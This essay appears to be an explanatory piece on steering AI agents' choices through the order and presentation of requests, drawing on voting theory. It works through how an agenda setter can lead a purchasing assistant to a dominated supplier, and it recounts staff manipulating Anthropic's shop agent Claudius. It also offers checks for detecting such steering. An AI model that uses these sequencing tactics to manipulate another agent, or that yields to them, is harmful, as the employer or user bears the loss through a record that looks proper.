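# Steering an AI Agent's Choices Through the Order of Requests

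## What it means to steer an agent by the order of requests

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a chooser compares, and in what order. Political scientists have studied it since Duncan Black's work on committees in the 1940s, because whoever schedules a series of votes can often influence which proposal wins. People now have a similar power over AI agents, meaning language models that make choices or take actions for someone, often with tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. The user usually presents options in stages, asking the agent to compare two, then adding a third and a fourth, so each answer removes an option before the next request. The agent can end up choosing something it would have rejected if it had seen all the options together.

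### A choice among four suppliers

Suppose a company's purchasing assistant has to choose among four suppliers, A, B, C and D. It compares any two of them on price, speed and quality, and picks the one that comes out ahead on at least two of the three. Its rankings look like this:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | D | C | B |
| Speed | B | A | D | C |
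| Quality | C | B | A | D |

The user first asks the assistant to choose between A and B. A is cheaper, but B is faster and has better quality, so the assistant picks B. The user then asks it to choose between B and C. B is faster, but C is cheaper and has better quality, so the assistant picks C. Finally, the user asks it to choose between C and D. C has better quality, but D is cheaper and faster, so the assistant orders from D.

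D is a bad purchase. A is cheaper, faster and better than D, so no way of weighing the three criteria could put D first. Yet the assistant applied its rule correctly at every step, and an auditor who read its log would find three sound decisions. The problem is that the user asked about only three of the six possible pairs, and A against D was not one of them. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, works through the same rankings, with three committee members in place of the three criteria, and points out that a sequence of votes like this can never expose the inconsistency behind it.

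The user could also have steered the assistant to any of the other suppliers. Starting with C and D, then adding A and then B, makes the assistant choose B. Starting with D and A, then adding B and then C, leads to C, and starting with B and C, then adding D and then A, leads to A. Neither the facts about the suppliers nor the assistant's rule changes between these orders. Voting theory explains why such an order exists for each of the four suppliers.

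An agenda is the order and grouping in which options reach a chooser, and whoever decides it is the agenda setter, in this case the user. Research on committees uses the word in nearly the same way. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) defines an agenda as the order in which a committee votes on binary questions. The assistant reached D by a stepwise choice, a series of smaller choices that are usually between two options at a time. A full-list choice is the choice an agent makes when it sees all the options together.

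The two can differ in the example because the assistant's preferences are not transitive. If preferences are transitive, an agent that prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. The assistant prefers D to C, C to B and B to A, so transitivity would require it to prefer D to A. Instead it prefers A to D, which makes a loop called a preference cycle. The smallest possible cycle has three members, and the example also contains one of these, since A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. The cycles appear only when the majority rule combines the criteria, each of which gives a consistent ranking on its own.

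If an assistant gave every supplier a single overall score, a user could not steer it by reordering the questions, because the supplier with the best score would win in any order. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) separates the content of an agenda, meaning the options on it, from its structure, the sequence of intermediate choices. Transitive preferences protect a chooser only against manipulation of the structure. A user can still take the cruder approach of never mentioning supplier A, which keeps the assistant from choosing A however consistent its preferences are.

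### Four routes to a different outcome

A preference cycle is one of four ways in which presentation can change what an agent chooses. For example, an assistant might prefer a hall to a restaurant on cost, the restaurant to a hotel for its food, and the hotel to the hall for its parking, so the venue it books depends on which pair it compares first. Real models produce such loops. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose between every pair in lists of 50 items and found more inconsistency than random noise around a single ranking could explain. They attribute it to several coherent rankings inside one model, much as the purchasing assistant has separate rankings for price, speed and quality. The parallel is loose because, in their account, each answer draws on one of the rankings at random, so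 a user who knew about a loop could shift the odds at each step but not dictate the result.

Position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in a list or pair, does not require a cycle. An assistant with this bias books the flight at the top of the search results even though the one below it costs less and leaves at the same time. In *The Default Trap* (2026), reversing the order of an account list reduced how often a tool-using agent chose the default option by 63 to 98 percentage points across six combinations of task and model. The supplier example does not involve position bias, because the assistant would give the same answer to "B or A?" as to "A or B?".

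Framing means changing the wording, labels or defaults of a choice without changing the options. An assistant might renew a software subscription because the vendor's page marks renewal as "recommended", when it would have chosen a competitor if the page had presented the same terms neutrally. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading models on several such changes, including defaults, suggestions and highlighted information.

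Selecting what an agent sees is closely related to framing, although strictly it does change the options or the evidence. A manager who forwards only three of seven job applications shapes the assistant's shortlist without arguing for any candidate. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, varied the evidence and kept the options fixed. When a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, read a set of ordinary posts that favoured office work, it switched from a remote-first policy to a hybrid one in 34 of 50 trials. Reordering a fixed set of posts had no detectable effect on it, and another model chose the hybrid policy whatever it read.

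A carry-over effect occurs when earlier requests or answers in a conversation change the answer to a later request. For example, an assistant that has just praised a candidate's cover letter may rate the candidate's thin work history more kindly than it would in a new conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates this influence by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measuring how far its answer to a different question shifts, with no instruction to be consistent. The purchasing assistant shows no carry-over, because it would also prefer D to C in a new conversation. The earlier questions mattered only because they had already eliminated A.

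The four can look alike, since in each case the user asked some questions and got a surprising supplier, but different checks tell them apart. Swapping the two options within a question exposes position bias, rewording the question exposes framing, and asking it in a fresh conversation exposes carry-over. If the loop persists after these checks, the preferences themselves are cyclic. Chawla and colleagues used the first two checks, showing every pair in both orders and under four wordings, and also randomised the item labels.

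### Who holds the control

In most experiments on models, someone other than the user controls how the options are presented. Sellers write the descriptions that agents read. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how sales language and list position affect which software tool an agent picks. Platforms decide on layout, the order of listings and promotional badges. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces a mock online shop that randomises all of these, along with prices and ratings, to measure how each affects an agent's purchases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) presents a tool that alters real web pages before the agent sees them.

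Other agents can exert control through timing. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for customers received proposals from agents acting for businesses, and every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Response speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

Sometimes nobody intends the order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) notes that a parliament's agenda may depend on the speaker or the government, but also on the order in which members happened to submit their proposals. An employee who asks an assistant about supplier quotes as they arrive is also following an accidental order.

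A user can use some of these methods too, such as reordering a list before pasting it into a chat, praising one option, or leaving another out. A user usually cannot change the ranking on a marketplace's page or make one seller reply before another. But unlike a seller with a fixed product page, a user sees each answer before deciding what to ask next. In the supplier example, someone who wanted D and did not know the assistant's rankings could discover them by asking about pairs, then open a new conversation and ask the questions in the order that leads to D. Evidence about sellers and platforms therefore applies only partly to users, and it leaves out their main advantage, which is the ability to adapt their questions to the assistant's answers.

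### Steering and ordinary instruction

The user's case also differs from the seller's because the agent works for the user. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Principals include users and operators, the businesses that build products on the model. Web pages and sellers' messages are not principals, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A product page that moves an agent towards a worse purchase is therefore outside interference, while an agent that follows its user to the same purchase may simply be doing its job. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within the user's own life and purview, even where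 Claude disagrees.

A person who is buying for themselves, knows about A and still wants D can say "order from D", and little changes if they lead the agent to D with three questions instead. Narrowing the options is an ordinary part of giving instructions. A user who says "only look at C and D" may have had a bad experience with A that they don't want to explain.

Steering differs from instruction in that the agent can't see what the user is asking of it. When a user states an outcome or restriction in an instruction, the agent can follow it, question it or refuse. Steering produces the outcome through the order of requests, none of which mentions it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related distinction for the company's own models. Users may shift tone and style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction should override defaults such as truthfulness and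 objectivity, so that the change stays visible. OpenAI was writing about factual stance, but the same reasoning applies to purchasing.

Visibility matters most when the agent also answers to someone else. Suppose the employee who talks to the purchasing assistant has a cousin at supplier D. If the employee wrote "Order from D, whatever the others offer", the assistant might refuse or call a manager. The three innocent questions lead to the same order and leave a record that looks proper. The employer loses money, even though it is also one of the agent's principals. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat an operator's messages much like those of a fairly trusted employer, and to give users slightly less latitude by default.

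Something similar happened in a shop that Anthropic set up in its own offices, run by an agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Anthropic reported, staff talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to get their own prices cut. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an episode from the second phase, when Claudius held a vote to name the "CEO" agent that would manage it. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the project's overseers had to take the post back. The customers controlled the order of the requests, but the episode is weak evidence about the effect of order itself, because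 the sequence included a false claim and nobody tried asking Claudius outright to put Mihir in charge. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful.

Users can also mislead themselves, and this may well be more common. The employee with no cousin at D, who asks about each quote as it arrives, ends up with the same bad supplier and has no reason to suspect a mistake. Askell and colleagues distinguish between a user's immediate desires and final goals. Here the employee's immediate desire is an answer to "C or D?", and "D" satisfies it. The final goal is a good supplier, and an assistant pursuing that goal would mention that A, which it had dropped two questions earlier, beats D on every count.

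### The test

The same test applies whether the employee is scheming or careless, namely whether the agent would have rejected the outcome if it had seen the full list. D fails this test because A beats it on everything, which an assistant looking at all four suppliers would notice. B is harder to judge. Some orders of questions lead to B, but no supplier on the full list beats all the others, so the assistant would need a further rule to choose, and that rule might well select B. In that case, the agenda has decided the outcome, but the outcome isn't one the agent would reject.

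The test also applies to cases of position bias. When two tools in *Advertising to Agents* had identical listings, two of the models tested chose the first-listed one 72 percentage points more often. The seller listed second has reason to complain, but the user doesn't, because either tool would have served equally well.

The test needs some care because the order and wording of a full list can also affect the agent's choice. A fair version shows the agent every available option, including any that the agenda setter left out, in plain language and in a fresh conversation, and repeats the question with the options in different orders. Even then, an agent may choose worse from a long list than from a short series of pairs, so it is unclear whether the full-list choice should be the standard.

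## What voting theory proves about control of the agenda

The purchasing assistant in the supplier example works like a small committee. Replace it with three managers who have one vote each: a finance manager who ranks the suppliers by price, an operations manager who ranks them by speed, and an engineer who ranks them by quality. The assistant's two-out-of-three rule becomes a majority vote, so theorems about majority voting apply to both. The managers would settle the six possible pairs like this:

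| Pair | Winner | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | Operations, engineer |
| A or C | A | Finance, operations |
| A or D | A | All three |
| B or C | C | Finance, engineer |
| B or D | B | Operations, engineer |
| C or D | D | Finance, operations |

### Two ways of working through a list

Legislatures mostly vote on a list of options in one of two ways. Under the amendment procedure, which the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland use, voters choose between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on through the list. Under the successive procedure, which Germany, Denmark and many other European countries use, voters accept or reject one option at a time until one gets a majority. If all the earlier options fail, the last wins by default.

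A user who asks an assistant "A or B?" and then "B or C?" is using the amendment procedure. A user who asks "Will A do?" and, after a no, "Will B do?" is using the successive procedure. Real agendas are often more complicated. Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making* describes how members of the US Congress handle two conflicting amendments to a bill by accepting or rejecting each in turn, then comparing the resulting bill with existing law. Conversations with an agent probably mix the two procedures at least as freely.

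The outcome also depends on how people vote. A sincere voter treats each vote as if it were the last and backs the option they like better. This rule is clear enough for a choice between two options but less obvious under the successive procedure, as Barberà and Gerber (2017) point out in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*. There, the usual assumption is that a sincere voter accepts an option only if they prefer it to everything still to come.

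On that assumption, the order A, B, C, D also leads to supplier D under the successive procedure. Only the finance manager prefers A to all the others, only the operations manager prefers B to both C and D, and only the engineer prefers C to D. The committee therefore rejects A, B and C, and D wins by default.

### Condorcet winners and top cycles

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise vote. The supplier example has none, because every supplier loses at least once. But suppose B improves its quality, so the engineer now ranks it above C. B then beats A, C and D, so it wins an amendment vote in any order. Whenever B enters, it beats the current survivor and then every option that follows. A user who wanted another supplier would have to leave B off the list.

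The successive procedure gives a Condorcet winner less protection. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives an example with three sincere voters and four options, here called P, Q, R and S:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R | S |
| 2 | S | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P | S |

P beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if P comes up first, voter 2 rejects it hoping for S, and voter 3 rejects it hoping for Q or R. Voters 1 and 3 then accept Q, which P would have beaten. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* notes that a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last. A majority then rejects every earlier option because it prefers to wait for the Condorcet winner.

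When there is no Condorcet winner, the options that can win an amendment vote are those in the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the top cycle's only member. In the supplier example, the top cycle contains all four suppliers.

Nicholas Miller proved in 1977 that sincere voters can end up with any member of the top cycle, and with nothing else. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* shows how to find the order that makes a chosen member win. If no pair ties, the members of the top cycle always form a loop in which each beats the next. In the supplier example, the loop runs D, C, B, A and back to D. To make D win, the setter starts with A, which beats D, then adds B, which beats A, then C, which beats B, and finally D. Any options outside the top cycle go first. They can't win, because once a member of the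 top cycle has entered, only another member can beat it.

This power exists only where preferences contain a cycle, and real rankings seldom do. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* reports a test on PrefLib, an online library of preference data. On average, reordering the agenda could make fewer than 5% of the losing options win under the amendment procedure, and about 10% under the successive procedure. None of those rankings came from language models, so the figures don't show how often a user could steer one.

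### Knockout brackets

A user can also split up the comparisons, asking "A or B?" in one chat and "C or D?" in another, then comparing the two winners. This is a knockout bracket, as in a tennis tournament. De Baets and De Santis (2024) prove in *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners* that with four options, at least one can never win. A winner needs two victories, and the six possible pairs produce only six victories, so at most three options can have two each. In the supplier example, only A and B have two. Two of the three possible brackets lead to B and one leads to A, so a user who wants C or D has to ask the questions in sequence instead.

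That protection can disappear with eight options. De Baets and De Santis construct a committee of nine voters whose preferences allow any of eight candidates to win, given the right bracket. The construction extends to 16 candidates, 32 and so on, with four more voters each time the number of candidates doubles. With 16 or more candidates, any of them can still win even if the organisers keep two favourites apart until the final. The proof shows that such committees exist but not how common they are.

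### The McKelvey–Schofield theorem

Many decisions involve quantities that vary continuously, such as a price or a delivery date. Each possible deal is a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity. Suppose every voter has an ideal point and prefers deals closer to it. With one dimension, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. With two or more, there is almost never one, and Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is none, the top cycle fills the whole space.

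McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Norman Schofield had published a version for smooth preferences the year before, and the two results make up the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. If voters are sincere, a setter can use a series of majority votes to move from almost any point to almost any other. The end point can even be worse, in every voter's view, than some other option, as D was in the supplier example.

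Three voters whose ideal points form a triangle are enough to show how this works. Reflecting the current proposal across the line through two of those points gives a mirror image that is exactly as far from each of those two voters as the proposal is. A point just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both, so they outvote the third. The setter then repeats this with another pair, and by choosing the right pair each time can move the outcome further and further from what anybody wants.

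The theorem doesn't imply that a real setter can do this easily. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the theorem's assumptions: the setter knows everyone's preferences and can hold as many votes as necessary, in any order, and voters vote sincerely and switch to a new proposal even if it is only slightly better. If the existing arrangement must be voted on last, as it normally is under Anglo-American rules, the setter can reach only points that beat it directly.

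The number of votes needed is a serious obstacle to steering the outcome through the agenda. Feld and colleagues measure disagreement by the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has at most half the voters' ideal points on either side. One vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1, moving the outcome 20 units further out takes at least ten votes, with proposals that swing from one side of the space to the other. If each proposal also has to lie within 6 units of the last, one vote can move the outcome outwards by at most 0.58 units from a point 10 units from the centre, and by at most 0.2 units from a point 30 units out. Moving inwards is much easier, since two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre.

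The theorem also depends on disagreement between voters, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that gives every deal a single overall score. When the choice is from a short list, the agenda setter can use only any cycles that exist among the listed options.

### Voters who look ahead

The managers could avoid supplier D by thinking ahead. Suppose they know each other's rankings and know that the order will be A, B, C, D. If C reaches the final vote, it will lose to D, so choosing C in the second vote leads to D. If B reaches the final vote, it will win. The engineer therefore backs B in the second vote despite liking C best, and the operations manager backs B too. A would also go on to win overall if it won the first vote, so that vote is effectively a choice between A and B. B wins it and is the final choice, whereas sincere voting in the same order produced D.

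No other order brings D back under the amendment procedure. Jeffrey Banks showed in 1985 that forward-looking voters can only reach options in what is now called the Banks set. An option is in this set if it heads a chain in which each option beats all those below it, and no option outside the chain beats every member.

- A heads the chain A, D, C. Only B is outside it, and B loses to C.
- B heads the chain B, A, D. Only C is outside it, and C loses to A.
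- C heads the chain C, B. A and D are outside it, and both lose to B.
- D heads only two chains, D alone and D, C. A beats both members of the longer chain, so D is not in the Banks set.

Looking ahead therefore rules out the bad purchase, but the setter can still choose among A, B and C. Barberà and Gerber prove that the amendment procedure never leads forward-looking voters to an option that is worse for everyone than another on the list.

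The successive procedure offers no such guarantee. The setter can still get any option in the top cycle, and the order D, C, B, A produces D. The managers know that if they reject D, they will accept C, because rejecting C would lead to B. The finance and operations managers prefer D to C, so they accept D at once. All three managers prefer A to D, but A is last in the order, so they never vote on it.

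Barberà and Gerber therefore conclude that the successive procedure is more open to manipulation than the amendment procedure. A setter can get every outcome under the successive procedure that they can get under the amendment procedure, and sometimes others as well. This holds however many votes a proposal needs to pass.

Requiring a larger majority does not reliably prevent manipulation. A simple majority leaves the setter with no power in the widest range of cases, but once manipulation is possible, no threshold is always best. Unanimity gives the setter the most power under the amendment procedure. For example, an assistant that switched supplier only when the newcomer won on all three criteria would stay with whichever of A, B and C the user mentioned first.

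The Banks set limits the agenda setter only if voters know the order in advance. Feld and colleagues observe that when a setter introduces options one at a time, voters have no real alternative to voting sincerely. An assistant that learns of each quote only when it arrives is in the same position.

The limit also assumes that the setter can't change the order along the way. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last result, when voters expect this. One of the paper's examples has the same pattern of majorities as the supplier example. Suppose the company already uses A, the setter prefers D, then C, then B, then A, and there will be exactly three votes. The setter proposes B, then C, then D, and all three proposals pass.

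The finance manager votes for B, even though it is the most expensive supplier, because the managers can work out what the setter will do next. If they accept B, the setter will propose C and then D. If they reject it, the setter will propose B again and then C, and the company will end up with C. The finance and operations managers prefer D to C, so they vote for B, and the same two managers form the majority in the other votes. The company ends up with D even though everyone prefers A, the supplier it started with.

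Ali and colleagues show that this works whenever two conditions hold. First, for every option except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Second, there must be enough votes before a known deadline, and one fewer than the number of options is always enough. Without a deadline, the setter's power is much weaker, because voters can expect any decision to come up again.

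Letting voters add options also limits the agenda setter. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) find that if any voter can add options, and voters foresee what others will add, outcomes under the amendment procedure stay in the Banks set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always gets onto the agenda and wins.

Adding an option can still be a tactic. Dutta and colleagues cite a 1950s US bill to fund local schools. Representative Powell proposed an amendment that would deny money to segregated schools. In their simplified version, the original bill would beat the status quo, but the amended bill would beat the original and then lose to the status quo. A member who wanted no funding could therefore gain by supporting the amendment.

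### A setter who doesn't know the votes

McKelvey's setter knows how everyone will vote, but a user dealing with an unfamiliar assistant does not know how it will choose. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* shows that this knowledge matters less than it seems. In its model, a committee ranks a set of options through pairwise votes, and its chair chooses the pairs without knowing anyone's preferences. If the committee has put X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z without a vote.

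The chair's best method is insertion sort, starting with a vote between her two least favourite options. She then compares her third least favourite with the top option in the ranking so far, and moves down the ranking until it wins a vote or reaches the bottom. She adds the remaining options in the same way, ending with her favourite. If only first place matters, an amendment vote that runs from her least favourite option to her favourite gives the same winner, and her favourite has to win only one vote because it enters last.

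A user who prefers D, then C, then B, then A, and who knows nothing about the purchasing assistant, would therefore ask about A and B first, then add C, then D. This is the same sequence that led to the bad purchase in the supplier example.

Even if the chair had known the votes, she could not have reached a ranking that matches her preferences on every pair that insertion sort gets right and on other pairs too. A chair who cares only about first place may still gain from knowing the votes. In one example with four options, insertion sort puts her second choice on top. If she had known the votes, she could have put her favourite there, but only by letting her last choice finish above her second.

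The proof assumes that the committee gives the same answer about a pair whenever that pair comes up, so it would fail for an agent with carry-over effects. The same mathematics also applies to a single leader whose adviser decides which comparisons to put to him.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

An agenda setter can have power even without a voting cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which an official proposes a budget and voters must either accept it or get a spending level fixed by law. They assumed the official wants to spend as much as possible.

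Suppose the median voter in a town wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal leaves the schools with $6 million, that voter will accept anything up to $14 million, because $14 million is no further from the ideal than $6 million is. The school board therefore proposes $14 million. Other fall-back levels give different results:

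| Budget if voters reject the proposal | Largest budget they will accept |
|---|---|
| $2 million | $18 million |
| $6 million | $14 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $10 million or more | No increase |

The worse the fall-back, the more the board can get. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters may therefore be better off if the board can raise some tax without their approval, because this removes the threat of having no schools at all.

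Their model allows only one vote, whereas *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) considers a setter who keeps making proposals until voters, who each have some private information, accept one. As everyone becomes more patient and the information more precise, the setter can do as well as if the information were public, provided that all voters are equally well informed. If one voter is much better informed than the others, the setter's power depends on how far the voters' preferences differ.

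For an agent, the equivalent is a question like "Should we order from D, or go without parts this month?" An agent with consistent preferences may choose D, even though it would reject D if A were also on offer. Checking its choices for cycles would not reveal this kind of control.

### When the setter has no power

Barberà and Gerber prove that with forward-looking voters, the order of options makes no difference under either procedure exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. With sincere voters and no ties, the same is true of the amendment procedure. An agent is therefore safe from steering by a user who asks it to compare options in sequence if it meets the following conditions, each of which a tester can check:

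1. Every available option enters the comparison. A tester can compare the options in the conversation with those the agent could have found for itself.

2. One option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. With four options, confirming a suspected winner takes three comparisons, and finding out whether there is one takes at most six. A cycle among the losing options doesn't matter.

3. The agent's answers about pairs are free of position bias, framing effects and carry-over effects. The theorems take the results of the pairwise votes as fixed. If presentation can change those results, a user may be able to defeat even a Condorcet winner.

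4. The agent answers reliably. Suppose it picks the Condorcet winner over any rival 90% of the time. With four options, the Condorcet winner has a 90% chance of success if it enters last, but only about a 73% chance if it enters first and has to win three times. Testers therefore need to repeat each comparison and record how often each option wins.

5. The user asks the agent to choose between options, without forcing a choice between one proposal and a poor fall-back. If the user instead asks it to accept or reject options one by one, and it answers sincerely, a Condorcet winner is not enough. One option must then rank first on a majority of the agent's criteria, which a tester can check by asking for a full ranking on each criterion.

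## When a single chooser can be steered in theory

The three managers could be steered because they disagreed. When an agent works alone, the order of requests can matter only because of how the agent itself chooses. Its preferences may form a cycle, its choices may be partly random, or it may be unable to rank some options against others.

### Path independence

Reordering has no effect on an agent whose choices are path independent. This means that splitting a list into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Plott (1973) worked out several sets of axioms for this property. If c(S) stands for what the agent chooses from a list S, and S ∪ T for two lists put together, the condition is

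c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T))

for every pair of lists S and T.

An agent that always picks the highest option on one fixed ranking meets this condition. Suppose the highest option on the combined list, x, comes from S. Nothing in S ranks above x, so the agent picks x from S. Whatever it picks from T ranks below x, so it picks x in the final comparison too. The argument works however often the user splits the list. It also covers a user who adds options one at a time, because T can contain just one new option.

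If an agent always names exactly one option, path independence also implies that it has a fixed ranking. Suppose it picks x over y, and y over z. If a user asks about y and z first, the agent picks y, then picks x over y. If the user asks about x and y first, the agent picks x, then has to choose between x and z. Path independence requires the same final answer in either order, so the agent must pick x over z. Its choices are therefore transitive, which gives it a ranking. An agent with no fixed ranking must have some list on which choosing in stages gives a different answer from choosing from the full list.

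When two suppliers are equally good, an agent that always takes the first alphabetically still has a fixed ranking. If it always takes the newcomer instead, the user can decide which one it chooses, although the agent loses nothing either way.

An agent that may name several options can be path independent without having a single ranking of them. Suppose the purchasing assistant returned a shortlist, and dropped a supplier only when another beat it on price, speed and quality. It would drop D as soon as it compared D with A and keep the other three, so every order of requests would produce the shortlist A, B, C. The user could steer this assistant only by making it name one supplier at each step.

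### Cycles and the money pump

The purchasing assistant fails the test because its preferences form a cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should also expect cycles in a single person who judges by many criteria. Counting how many criteria favour each option ignores the size of each difference, so a supplier that is $1 cheaper gets the same credit as one that is $1,000 cheaper, a problem that a single weighted score avoids.

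Differences too small to notice can also cause cycles. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and so takes the smaller amount each time. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. An assistant that ignored price differences below $50 and then chose the faster supplier would have the same problem. Given suppliers at $100, $140 and $180, each faster than the last, it would switch from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but prefer the first to the third.

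Philosophers have long argued that such preferences are irrational because they turn their owner into a "money pump". An early source is *Outlines of a formal theory of value* (1955), by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, and pays the dean $20 to swap. The candidate likes an associate professorship at $5,500 even more, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and pays another $20 to get it. For the same reason, the candidate pays a third $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The candidate now has the original offer and $60 less.

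The purchase from supplier D has the same structure, except that the user doesn't have to charge for the swaps, since the employer bears the loss.

The candidate judged each swap as if it were the last. A candidate who knew all three offers in advance could reason backwards. They would accept the third swap if they reached it, so accepting the second would mean finishing with the full professorship and a $60 loss. They prefer the assistant professorship to that, so they stop after the first swap. This saves $40, but the job they end up with still depends on the dean's schedule. If the dean had started from the assistant professorship and followed the same cycle, the same reasoning would have led to the associate professorship.

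Gustafsson also constructs a money pump that works on people with foresight. Applied to the dean's contracts, it has three offers, which the dean announces in advance, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate professorship.
3. Take the assistant professorship.

A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying. But the candidate knows they would accept the third offer, because the assistant professorship pays more. The second offer is therefore a choice between becoming an associate professor and becoming an assistant professor, and the candidate would choose associate. The first offer is then a choice between paying $20 to keep the full professorship and becoming an associate professor, so the candidate pays.

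Gustafsson requires the candidate to know the whole schedule, because someone can lose to a better-informed person without being irrational. This requirement matters for showing that cycles are irrational, but a company loses just as much when its agent simply knows less than the user.

### Choices that are partly random

A user can also steer an agent whose preferences contain no cycles if its answers vary when it faces the same question again. Suppose three suppliers, X, Y and Z, are equally attractive and the agent chooses among them at random. If the user offers all three at once, each has a one-third chance of being chosen. If the user instead asks the agent to choose between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z, Z's chance rises to one half because it has to win only once, while X and Y each have a one-quarter chance because they have to win twice.

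The gap widens as the list grows. With five equally attractive suppliers, the last to enter still wins half the time, compared with one fifth of the time when all five are offered at once. Each of the first two has to win four times in a row, which happens one time in 16.

This agent follows the constant ratio model, which gives each option a weight and makes its chance of selection equal to its share of the total weight:

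P(x from S) = u(x) ÷ (sum of u(y) for every y in S)

The name refers to the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen, which stays the same whatever else is on the list. Language models that sample their answers work similarly, because they convert a score for each possible next word into a probability. The resemblance is close only if an option's score doesn't depend on the other options or on its position in the list.

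Entering last also helps an unattractive option. If the user's favourite has a weight of 1 and its two rivals have a weight of 2 each, it wins 20% of the time from the full list, 33% if it enters last and 11% if it enters first. Under this model, entering last always improves on the full list when there are at least two rivals, because the option competes with one survivor instead of all its rivals at once.

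*Agendas and Consumer Choice* (Hauser, 1986) examines which kinds of agenda affect which kinds of random chooser. In a bottom-up agenda, such as a pairwise sequence or a knockout bracket, the chooser picks a winner within each group and then compares the winners. In a top-down agenda, the chooser picks a group first and then an option within it, as when a tourist decides on Italian food before looking at restaurants.

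Top-down agendas have no effect under the constant ratio model. If X and Y form one group and Z the other, the agent picks the first group two thirds of the time and then picks X from it half the time, so X keeps its one-third chance. Hauser proves that no other probabilistic rule is immune to every top-down agenda. Bottom-up agendas can change the result even under the constant ratio model, as the example with three suppliers shows. Hauser knew of no probabilistic rule that is immune to them.

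The constant ratio model is known to handle similar options poorly. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk, and the dealer adds a second Accord that is trivially different from the first. The model gives each car a one-third chance, so the Accords' combined share rises from 50% to 67%. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects to address this problem. In his model, the chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats the process until one option remains.

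Hauser applies the model to a market with four televisions, which are either colour or black-and-white and either large consoles or portables. Suppose the features have these weights: colour 4, black-and-white 1, console 3, portable 2. The chooser starts with "colour" 40% of the time and then prefers the console 60% of the time. It starts with "console" 30% of the time and then prefers colour 80% of the time. Each route contributes 24%, so the colour console has a 48% chance from the full list. Hauser's formulas give the following results for different agendas:

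| How the chooser goes through the list | Colour console | Colour portable | Black-and-white console | Black-and-white portable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-down: colour or black-and-white, then console or portable | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-down: colour console and black-and-white portable as one group, the other two as another | 39% | 26% | 18% | 17% |
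| Bottom-up: first compare sets that differ only in colour | 50% | 35% | 9% | 6% |
| Bottom-up: first compare sets that differ only in size | 46% | 27% | 17% | 10% |

A top-down agenda makes no difference here if it divides the televisions by one of their features. Hauser proves that the same is true of any top-down agenda that follows the options' own divisions, when the options fill a complete grid of features, as the televisions do, or form a tree, such as cars divided by country and then by make. Every other top-down agenda changes the chances, apart from coincidences in the weights.

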